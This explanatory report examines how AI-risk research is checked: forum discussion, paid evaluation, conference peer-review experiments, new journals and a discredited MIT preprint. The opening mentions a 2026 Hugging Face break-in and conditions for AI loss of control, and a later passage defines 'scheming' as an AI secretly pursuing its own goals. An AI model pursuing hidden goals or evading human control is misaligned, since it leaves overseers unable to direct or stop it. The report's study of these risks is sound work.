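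Between annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short briefs on fast-moving subjects, much like the Key Updates. The first, on the Hugging Face break-in, appeared on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after METR's investigation. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be out while world leaders were in New York. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present that summer. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

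The brief may seem to contradict the February report, whose summary says that current systems can't pose this risk. The difference comes partly from new evidence and partly from different definitions. In the report, loss of control means that there is no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel's wider definition covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A break-in that people eventually halted could therefore meet the panel's definition but not the report's. Bommasani warns that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment it, and these two official definitions of the same term are a small example.

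The three efforts also share people. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Four of the other 13 members of that committee have been senior advisers to the report, and Casper and Mindermann have also worked on it. This overlap helps keep the documents compatible and saves experts from starting from scratch each time. But when all three reach the same conclusion, a policymaker should not count it as three independent opinions.

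## How much scrutiny do forum posts get?

The International AI Safety Report collects comments for months before publication. Forum authors publish first, and readers check a post only if it interests them. A popular post can get expert criticism within a day, but nobody is responsible for checking it step by step, and an unpopular post may get no comments.

### How the forums check work

On LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, readers vote posts and comments up or down. Votes from high-scoring users count for more, and posts with many votes stay visible for longer. A high score shows that people liked a post, but voting takes one click, so they may not have checked it. Most of the checking happens in the comments, where a reader can point out a mistake and the author can answer in public.

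The Alignment Forum also selects its members. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that a forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. According to Transformer, researchers have to gain "significant trust" from existing members to join, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Selection should make members' votes and comments better informed, but it lets existing members decide who counts as an expert.

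LessWrong also has a slower check, a yearly review of older posts. Users nominate posts they still find valuable, write reviews of what has held up and what hasn't, and then vote on the best. By then a post is usually between one and two years old, so reviewers can judge it with hindsight. One critic on the site objected that this is far too late to find out whether a post's claims even make sense, because a dozen later posts may already have built on them. Posts that nobody nominates don't get reviewed in this process.

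Some authors ask people they know for feedback before they post. One entrant in an AI alignment contest emailed friends before submitting, and more than 70% of them replied. The entry won $2,000. The author then asked for feedback in a public comment, which became the top comment on the prize announcement, and got three short comments.

### The case for open discussion

In the best-known defence of this system, the LessWrong post *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*, Wei Dai argues that discussion after publication is faster, visible to everyone, and open to anyone with a relevant point. A journal editor has to guess which two or three people are most likely to find the flaw in a paper, whereas on a forum someone who can spot it only has to come across the post.

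Corrections sometimes come from people no editor would have asked to review a paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012) recounts that the medical journal *Pediatrics* began to publish readers' comments online in 1998 under the name "post-publication peer-review", and that one memorable statistical correction came from a grocery store clerk. The writer, who had launched and named the scheme, later decided that the name was wrong because the comments were online letters, some of them very good, rather than peer review.

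Journal referees agree to read a paper, whereas nobody has to read a forum post. Suppose three referees each have a 30% chance of spotting a certain error. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A casual forum reader might have only a 1% chance of spotting and reporting the same error. With 200 readers, the chance that somebody reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, but with 20 readers it is only 18%. These figures are invented, but they show why forum readers may catch more errors in popular posts than journal referees would, and far fewer in other posts.

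Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016) makes a similar objection. Without something like a journal to select papers, popularity and the author's following will determine what people read. Journals are also biased towards famous names, but unknown authors can still get published in them, and every paper they publish has had some review. The post also cites the blog's own experiment, which it calls contrived and simplified, where the accuracy of solutions rose from 39% to 78% after review.

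Getting no response can also discourage people from posting. One long-standing LessWrong user told Wei Dai that this felt very discouraging, even when the topic was exciting, and guessed that it was worse for users with lower standing.

### Is the community too small?

The calculation above assumes that readers miss errors independently of one another. Critics of AI safety research worry that readers all share a mistaken assumption, in which case 200 of them may be no better than one at catching the resulting errors.

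David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. In a 2023 LessWrong post, which Transformer describes, he listed their answers: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger thought they were failing to reach people they didn't know, some of whom might have useful expertise, at a time when more academics were taking AI risk seriously. He suggested that funders could make grants conditional on "legible" work, meaning work that academic researchers can read, judge and build on. He added, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects a researcher from competitors who might do the work better.

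According to Transformer, frustrated researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, often "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. A paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, warned of groupthink because a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the studies. Many of these authors also share funders, offices and friends. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Kemp's co-author called for more academically credible work, more funding for critics and less dependence on a few large donors. That post appeared on the EA Forum, so the community at least gives its critics a hearing.

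One forum user replied to Krueger's post that thousands of people already had to produce legible work to get funding, and asked what a dozen more would change. Another, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, thought that for some projects, aiming for a conference would cut useful research by half or more, especially if it changed which problems people chose. This researcher had reached many neuroscientists by contacting them directly. Some people with peer-reviewed papers had even replied that nobody else seemed to have read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees.

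Another commenter, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, said that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss forum posts in public, where everyone can learn from the exchange. Someone else responded to the charge of avoiding competition by pointing out that forum posts are free to read, while many journal articles are not.

A researcher who writes for both journals and forums was less convinced. This person wrote that it is easy to believe you are making progress when academic reviewers would quickly show that somebody had already done the work or that you hadn't thought it through. Another reader gave the example of forum users who were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if nobody had tried it before, although others had.

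Both sides have a point, but about different errors. Insiders can check whether an argument follows from assumptions they share, but they are less likely than outside reviewers to notice that the assumptions are doubtful or that the result is already known. A journal that drew all its referees from the same small community would have the same weakness. None of the critics measured how often forum posts repeat known results, so the size of the problem is unclear.

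### A popular post and its chain of reasoning

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* on his website, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He argued that one of the main ways of improving AI was about to become too expensive. If he is right, AI may advance more slowly than many people expect, so the argument deserves careful checking.

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. After training, a company can let the model reason for longer about each question, which researchers call inference scaling. This uses more computing power, or compute, per question.

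Ord wanted to know how much extra compute each method needs for the same improvement. AI companies rarely publish such figures, so he worked them out from charts:

1. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it showed two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more compute for inference, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times more compute for RL, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.
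2. The RL line is therefore about half as steep. Both charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same amount, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases. To match 100 times more inference, it needs 10,000 times more RL.
3. A chart for OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, the score rose from about 26% to 88%.
4. Two earlier estimates put 100 times more pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, on a par with 1,000 times more inference.
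5. By the rule in step 2, matching 1,000 times more inference takes 1,000², or 1,000,000, times more RL.

It would take about a million times more RL to get the benefit of one new GPT generation. Ord explains that scaling up RL had looked efficient only because companies started with so little of it. If RL goes from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, total compute rises by less than a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. A further million-fold increase would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

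### What did readers find?

The most useful criticism came on LessWrong. Ord had connected the flat RL line to an argument in his earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, that a model learns far less per unit of compute in RL than in pre-training. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, a reader Ord calls Jacob objected that a constant disadvantage moves the whole line sideways without making it flatter. Ord agreed that the explanation was not "quite the right shape".

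Ord then suggested a better argument. In a published training run for another model, answers had grown from 500 tokens to about 9,000 as RL went on, so each attempt used more compute than the last. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more attempts, which would halve the slope. A reader agreed with the calculation and suggested that controlling the length of the answers might help. The argument was thus corrected and improved within one public exchange.

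Jacob also doubted that the gap would stay so large. Companies had found it cheap to add compute and had neglected the quality of the training problems, and he expected better problems to make RL more efficient. In Ord's figures, RL needs three tenfold increases for each one in pre-training. Jacob guessed that the number would turn out to be between 1.5 and 2. That sounds like a small correction, but the number is an exponent:

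| Tenfold increases in RL for each one in pre-training | RL needed to match 100 times more pre-training |
|---|---|
| 3 (Ord's rounded figure) | 1,000,000 times |
| 2.9 (from the scores on the o3 chart) | about 640,000 times |
| 2.7 (from the scores on the o1 charts) | about 280,000 times |
| 2 (upper end of Jacob's guess) | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 (lower end of Jacob's guess) | 1,000 times |

The second and third rows use the approximate scores that Ord gives, without rounding the slope to exactly half. The resulting figures are well below a million, but his conclusion still holds because nobody can afford 280,000 times more compute either. If Jacob is right, however, further RL would be expensive but not out of the question.

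Step 4 is another weak point. Ord's November 2025 revision of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives the sources for the exchange rate between pre-training and inference, and one is a study of AI systems that play board games. Language models may behave differently, and the million depends on this rate as much as on the slopes.

Nobody in either discussion remeasured the slopes or tested that exchange rate. A later reply on LessWrong, apparently by Ord, gave 100,000 instead of the million, and nobody asked why. Only one reader tried to correct arithmetic in that reply, wrongly changing a ratio of 1:2 to 1:3. The ratio compared 100 times more RL with 10,000 times more inference, which are two and four tenfold increases, so 1:2 was right.

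The EA Forum's discussion was less technical. By June 2026 it had 54 comments, 22 of them in a thread started by Wei Dai, the defender of online discussion, about whether philosophers like Ord should work on forecasting at all. Ord found the question useful and had been asking himself the same thing, but nobody in the thread checked the numbers. The highest-scoring comment, with 50 points, was Ord's remark that his essays on the subject had drawn surprisingly little reaction. Comments that disputed his evidence scored four points or fewer.

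Still, some of those comments were quick and well informed. The day after the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a reader called Peter pointed out that the xAI chart had no numbers on it and that gains from RL seemed to follow an S-shaped curve. Peter was right about the curve, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a blogger's summary of a new paper by Khatri and colleagues. They fitted a curve that separates the ceiling a training method eventually reaches from how efficiently it gets there. Ord had also assumed that the straight lines on the charts were the middle of an S-curve, so the shape alone doesn't refute him. It matters more whether a better training method can raise the ceiling.

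Ord changed his wording after the discussion. He ended the original essay by saying that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". When a LessWrong reader quoted this passage, Ord agreed that it came across as stronger than he intended. In the November version, he writes that we "may be losing" that ability, and allows for one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL instead of one. He also adds a copy of the o1 charts with OpenAI's labels on the compute scale, which confirm that each chart covers a 100-fold increase. Oxford's repository lists this version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), as "Not peer reviewed".

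### Do only popular posts get checked?

Ord's other essays give a rough test. He had written a series on the subject, but only this essay was on the EA Forum, and Anthony DiGiovanni commented there that he hadn't known the series existed. In February 2026 the forum posted all of it and invited questions in a thread called *Scaling series*, with Ord replying once a day. The essays were no better or worse than before, but more people could easily find them.

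This is one author's experience, and a proper test would count substantive objections across thousands of posts, including those with few votes. But it fits that of the contest entrant, who heard from friends and hardly at all from strangers. Ord's essay also shows that popularity doesn't guarantee thorough checking. It had a score of 170 on the EA Forum and dozens of comments on each site, and readers improved its theory and wording but left its central number unchecked. Re-measuring a chart is dull, and a commenter gets more attention for a new idea than for confirming somebody else's figure.

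### Paying people to check

The Unjournal tries to solve this problem by choosing research that is already online and paying experts to evaluate it. It publishes their evaluations and ratings, but not the research itself. The author doesn't have to submit the work to a journal or take it down, and readers get an assessment from somebody who has agreed to read all of it. The Unjournal has evaluated several pieces on AI and catastrophic risk, including a survey of experts on good practice in AI safety and a study of a long-run forecasting tournament.

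In early January 2026, about ten weeks after Ord's essay came out, The Unjournal asked forum users whether it should commission an evaluation. It had also asked AI models for their opinions, which it posted on LessWrong. One model thought Ord's argument was strong on the importance of inference but weak on the million-fold figure and the claim that RL was near its limit. An automated audit gave the essay a C+. These reviews found the same weak step that a careful human reader might, with far less effort than a commissioned evaluation, but they only offered opinions about the argument and left the slopes to be measured.

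The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reported that by April there was still no independent audit of Ord's numbers, and that the organisation was asking whether it was too late for one. It noted that since October new training methods had seemed to get past points where RL had stopped helping, researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models had found that the gains depend on the training recipe, and David Manheim had published a mathematical critique of Ord's wider argument about scaling. The Unjournal had invited 16 people, including Manheim, to discuss what to do, and had received eight responses.

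Paying for a check doesn't make it quick. The Unjournal first has to decide that a post is worth evaluating, then find experts who have time, and it admits that it was too late for a rapid response. It also had to settle questions that commenters don't face, such as whether Ord should take part or stay out to keep the evaluation independent. It didn't want to duplicate the work of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue for technical research, either.

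One option under discussion was to audit only Ord's chain of numbers rather than review everything known about RL. This would probably suit a fast-moving subject better, since one person could re-measure the charts and test the exchange rate without waiting for the field to settle. The audit could still be useful, because AI's rapid progress in 2026 doesn't show that Ord was wrong. Better algorithms or longer reasoning could explain that progress as well as RL could. According to The Unjournal, Ord now describes his predictions as about "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards.

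## How well does peer review filter AI research?

Journals and conferences ask experts to read every paper they send out for review, so an unknown author doesn't have to attract readers first. Researchers have tested peer review by giving the same papers to two separate committees, and by hiding errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found.

### Two committees judge the same papers

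*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that its two authors ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the conference in 2021, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling reviewers that another committee had the same paper. They describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

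| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The two committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and most of their agreement was on papers they both rejected. In 2021 they made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of these the other committee rejected the paper. About half of the conference programme would have been different with the other set of reviewers.

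The reviewers still did better than chance. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). In the experiment, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence in a paper's favour. Conference honours for the best papers are even weaker evidence. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

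Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no relation to how often other researchers had cited them. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores had fewer citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

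For anyone who wants to rely on a safety result, the more serious disagreements are those where only one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method. In 2021 the conference rejected four papers for what looked like fatal flaws, even though one committee had accepted each of them. The experiment can't show how many flaws both committees missed.

### How many errors do reviewers find?

Medical journals have tested how well reviewers catch errors, although the studies are old. In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript with ten major errors to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and about two-thirds of the 203 who replied didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the same year Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper for reviewers at the *BMJ*, who commented on about two on average. The largest test was *What errors do peer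 reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), by Schroter, Black and colleagues. They gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

Finding 2.6 of nine errors is a success rate of 29%, close to the invented 30% in the earlier comparison of journal referees with forum readers. By the same calculation, three reviewers would all miss about three of the nine major errors. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are easier to see and reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

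Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* that newer studies plant errors in papers mostly to test AI reviewers, because large experiments with human reviewers are impractical. They split the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate criticisms, then applied a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise. The experiment had two committees, and only a third of the criticisms from one also came up in the other.

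Many of these issues are minor, so the figure doesn't mean that a reviewer misses 94% of serious errors. Reviewers also make mistakes. The paper's text clearly contradicted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against it. An AI model made that judgement from the final versions of the papers, and some authors may have added the missing material in response to the review, so the true share of mistaken criticisms is probably lower.

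Liu and colleagues suggest giving all reviewers of a paper the same checklist, which an AI model fills in from the text. In a trial with 20 people, this reduced the error in how they ranked papers from 0.48 to 0.22. However, the researchers measured the error against NeurIPS's 2021 ranking, which was partly due to luck.

### Is peer review getting worse?

NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 21,575 in its main track in 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, has grown even faster, from 4,833 reviewed papers for 2023 to 40,458 for 2027. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 125,048 reviews for the 2027 conference by early November 2026. At three hours each, these first-round reviews amount to about 188 years of full-time work.

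Nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment at ICLR, so Arbuzov and colleagues simulated it. They based the simulation on how much the first ratings of one paper differ from each other and how much ratings differ between papers. In the 2023 version, a second set of reviewers would accept 56% of the papers the first set accepted. In the 2027 version, they would accept 47%, compared with 32% if acceptance were random. The chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth rises from 13% to 25% between the two versions.

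Reviewers don't seem to have become more careless, at least up to 2025. They disagreed about a given paper as much as before, but gave fewer papers clearly high ratings, so more papers fell near the cutoff. The largest drop came in 2027 and was mostly due to how the conference handled the surge in submissions. It had about three reviews per paper instead of nearly four, and a four-level rating scale instead of a six-level one, which produced many ties. Going back to the earlier number of reviews would take about 50 more working years and recover less than half of the loss.

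In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) found no robust trend at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The two studies use different scores. Huang had only the final scores, which reviewers give after reading the authors' reply and each other's reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues found that this discussion roughly doubles the agreement between reviewers of the same paper. But reviewers can come to agree without judging the paper more accurately. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Steady final scores could therefore hide a decline in how well reviewers judge papers on their own. Both studies rely on models, and only another experiment with real committees would settle the question.

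### AI writes papers and reviews

Some of the surge in submissions comes from AI. ICLR complains that current systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" even for people who can't check any of the main claims. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author qualified to review other papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. For 2027 it limited each author to 20 papers, only one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors, but submissions still more than doubled. At ICML, another large conference, chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues are trying to stop people from submitting many small variations on one idea, a problem they think AI tools have made worse (*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*).

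STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further. Its committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author has to explain each one in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, against about 800 at the two previous editions. The loss of anonymity therefore didn't keep the numbers down, although there might have been even more submissions without the new rules. The videos may be more useful, because they test whether somebody understands the paper, which reviewers could once take for granted.

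Reviewers use AI too. Huang cites an estimate that AI had written or substantially changed about 11% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated in November 2025 that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on all its reviews and told the senior reviewers which reviews both detectors had flagged. Because detectors make mistakes and some reviewers only use AI to polish their writing, ICLR treated a flag as one sign of a poor review, not as proof.

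AI may improve reviewing when it is used openly. In a trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested changes, such as making a vague comment more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their text, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89% of the time. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers one clearly labelled AI review, for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But about half of the reviewers said the AI had missed things a person would catch, and it was weak at judging whether a result was new or important.

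*APRES* (2026) reports that AI committees also agree with each other more often than human ones do. Agreement alone doesn't make them better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would be consistent and still wrong.

AI models sometimes invent references. ICLR used software to check the references in its 2026 submissions, but it raised many false alarms. At least three people then looked at each flagged paper, and the conference rejected those with confirmed invented references. In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells detectors, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, only about 1% of the accepted papers. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's result false, but it does show that none of the reviewers had looked it up.

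Many reviewers at ICLR 2026 also lost the anonymity that lets them speak freely. Somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's reviews, and published the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempts at collusion followed, so the organisers reset all scores to their pre-discussion values and gave each paper a new senior reviewer.

### What arXiv's rule means for surveys of AI risk

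Conference reviewers now also help decide which review articles and position papers appear as preprints in arXiv's computer science section, under a rule the section announced in *Attention Authors*. Authors have to send proof that their paper was accepted, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it, according to The Decoder.

Peer review can delay an account of the evidence on AI risk by months. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors submitted papers in late May and heard the decision in late September. If the yearly report in the earlier example were held back four months for a decision, its publication lag would grow from two months to six. The average reader would then find evidence that was 12 months old instead of eight.

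When NeurIPS (2025) first opened a track for position papers, it received nearly 700 submissions and gave 496 of them full consideration. It accepted 40 of these, or about 8%, compared with about 25% in the main track. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers to be substantially human-written because AI-written ones put reviewing at acute risk.

While they wait, some authors can use a university repository. Stanford Libraries, for example, offers Stanford authors a DOI. Independent researchers, who write much of the work on AI risk, may not have that option. Some syntheses still get onto arXiv under the rule. The second International AI Safety Report came out three months after the rule and has an arXiv identifier. Moderators may have accepted the report's own outside review as sufficient, but they are unlikely to do the same for a survey by one or two unknown authors.

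### What peer review does well

Peer review's greatest strength is that it covers papers nobody would have chosen to read. When NeurIPS sent reviews to authors in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews, while a forum post by an unknown author may get none. Reviewers are also more independent than forum readers, because an editor or a matching system picked them and they usually have no stake in whether the author's argument becomes popular.

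Reviewers can require changes that a forum commenter can only request. For two papers in the 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, but they agreed on conditions that the authors had to meet, and the conference then accepted both papers. The final text stays fixed, so later critics know they are responding to the same claims that the reviewers approved. ICLR also publishes its reviews, even those of rejected papers, so readers can see the objections.

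ICLR lists another function of peer review that matters for AI risk, which is to give credibility to research that non-experts can't judge but must use, for example in making policy. The experiments suggest that a policymaker can reasonably trust an accepted paper more than a rejected one. But reviewers seldom repeat the work to see if they get the same result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even at the top of the margin of error, only 28% of papers would cite an independent check.

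### A journal for alignment research

Some alignment research suits neither conferences nor forums. A mathematical argument about how future AI systems might reason may not improve any benchmark, which makes it hard to publish at a machine learning conference. On a forum, there may be no one willing to check the proofs. The Alignment Journal, which started inviting papers in 2026, is intended for such research.

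Adam Shimi had earlier proposed a journal for alignment research in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Shimi argued that conference reviewers rarely judge a paper by its value for alignment, and that research on the Alignment Forum seldom gets deep feedback. Commenters worried that a new journal would have no prestige and would cut the field off from mainstream AI. One commenter, Ryan, thought it was too early. Ryan guessed that leading venues rejected about two great AI safety papers a year, and would have waited until that number passed 20.

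ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others. These were chosen at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The organisers published nine papers from the 2024 meeting, but this took more than eight months, which they called "silly" in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. They were happy with the quality of the papers and decided to continue.

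For the next meeting, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary to help people decide whether to read the paper. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the abstract, the cost was about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond after the conference. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet made the payments or asked reviewers about them, so it is hard to say what difference the money made.

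The reviewer abstracts look more promising, since they preserve criticism that acceptance alone would hide. One reviewer called a paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. Critics of the forums say that insiders often fail to notice when a result is such an extension. Another abstract includes a warning that a paper's theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might be disappointed. Authors can ask for changes to the abstract, and can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it.

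The Alignment Journal has adopted both ideas and plans to pay more. Under the schedule it proposed as a starting point, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review doubles that sum, and each week before the four-week deadline adds $100. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
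| Addition for excellence | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so they think an average payment of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable. A small journal with charitable funding can afford that, but paying $600 for each of the ICLR 2027 reviews would cost $75 million. Payment might also lead editors on a budget to prefer short papers, and many government employees can't accept the money, though they can have it donated to charity.

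The journal borrows several other features from forums. It lists manuscripts under review on its website, where researchers can volunteer to review them, but the discussion stays confidential. Its eight senior editors include university professors of statistics, neuroscience and engineering, and people known from the Alignment Forum. This mix should help with the complaint that researchers in the field only talk to each other. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

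It is too early to judge the journal's results. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It had announced no accepted papers by then, so there are no acceptance rates, review times or reviewer abstracts from it to compare with those of the conferences.

The journal's scope also limits its usefulness for AI strategy. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. This suits a peer-reviewed journal, because such claims suffer least from delay, but it excludes most tests of current models. Papers on governance are unlikely to get a review for now, and the editors turn away surveys "without deep synthesis". The journal requires a preprint but exempts kinds of paper that the servers don't take, so arXiv's rule needn't block a good survey of alignment theory. A survey of how governments should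 respond to the risk of losing control would still have to go elsewhere.

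## Which formats correct their mistakes?

Reviewers miss many errors before publication, so a format's reliability also depends on how well errors are corrected afterwards. A correction takes four steps: somebody notices the error, the author or an editor agrees that it is wrong, somebody changes the text or attaches a warning, and the people who relied on the old text find out. A format can be quick at one step and bad at another. For example, a wiki editor can change a wrong number within seconds, but a minister who quoted it last year probably won't hear about the change.

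### A preprint that its university disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool at random among 1,018 scientists who develop new materials, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the study. *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), a news item published on an MIT website on 10 January, reported that the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor had "raved" about it.

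That same month, a computer scientist came to the two economists with questions about the study, according to Futurism's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. MIT began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May 2025, less than six months after the paper first appeared, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Privacy law and MIT policy kept the university from publishing the review's findings, so outsiders still can't tell whether the experiment took place.

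On the day of MIT's statement, a blogger with a background in materials science listed warning signs that had been in the paper from the start, in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Hardly any company employs that many researchers across such unrelated materials. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in such a complicated trial. The paper also used a technique for comparing crystal structures that is hard even for specialists, and gave few details. Most of its readers were economists, and the blogger suspects that some materials scientist saw the problem early but had no quick way to tell them. The blogger argues that public comments on arXiv would have exposed it sooner. Peer review might not have helped, since an economics journal would probably have chosen economists as referees. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* had already asked for a revised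 version.

Getting the paper removed was harder than noticing the problem. MIT understood that only an author can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told Toner-Rodgers to make the request. When no request had come by 16 May, MIT wrote to arXiv itself. According to an editor's note in The Atlantic, arXiv then removed the paper because of concerns about the data and incomplete ethics requirements.

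By then, according to the EA Forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, academics had already cited the paper dozens of times, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had used it in its case that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service had also referred to it. The forum post itself contained an error, which a commenter pointed out. The paper had not been "retracted", because no journal had published it and arXiv had not yet acted.

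Whether readers found out depended on where they had read about the study. The Atlantic added its note to a podcast episode that featured Toner-Rodgers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data* (2025) reported MIT's statement to the site's readers, and Clancy apologised to subscribers of New Things Under the Sun. Someone who had seen the 44% figure in a colleague's briefing had to come across the news by chance.

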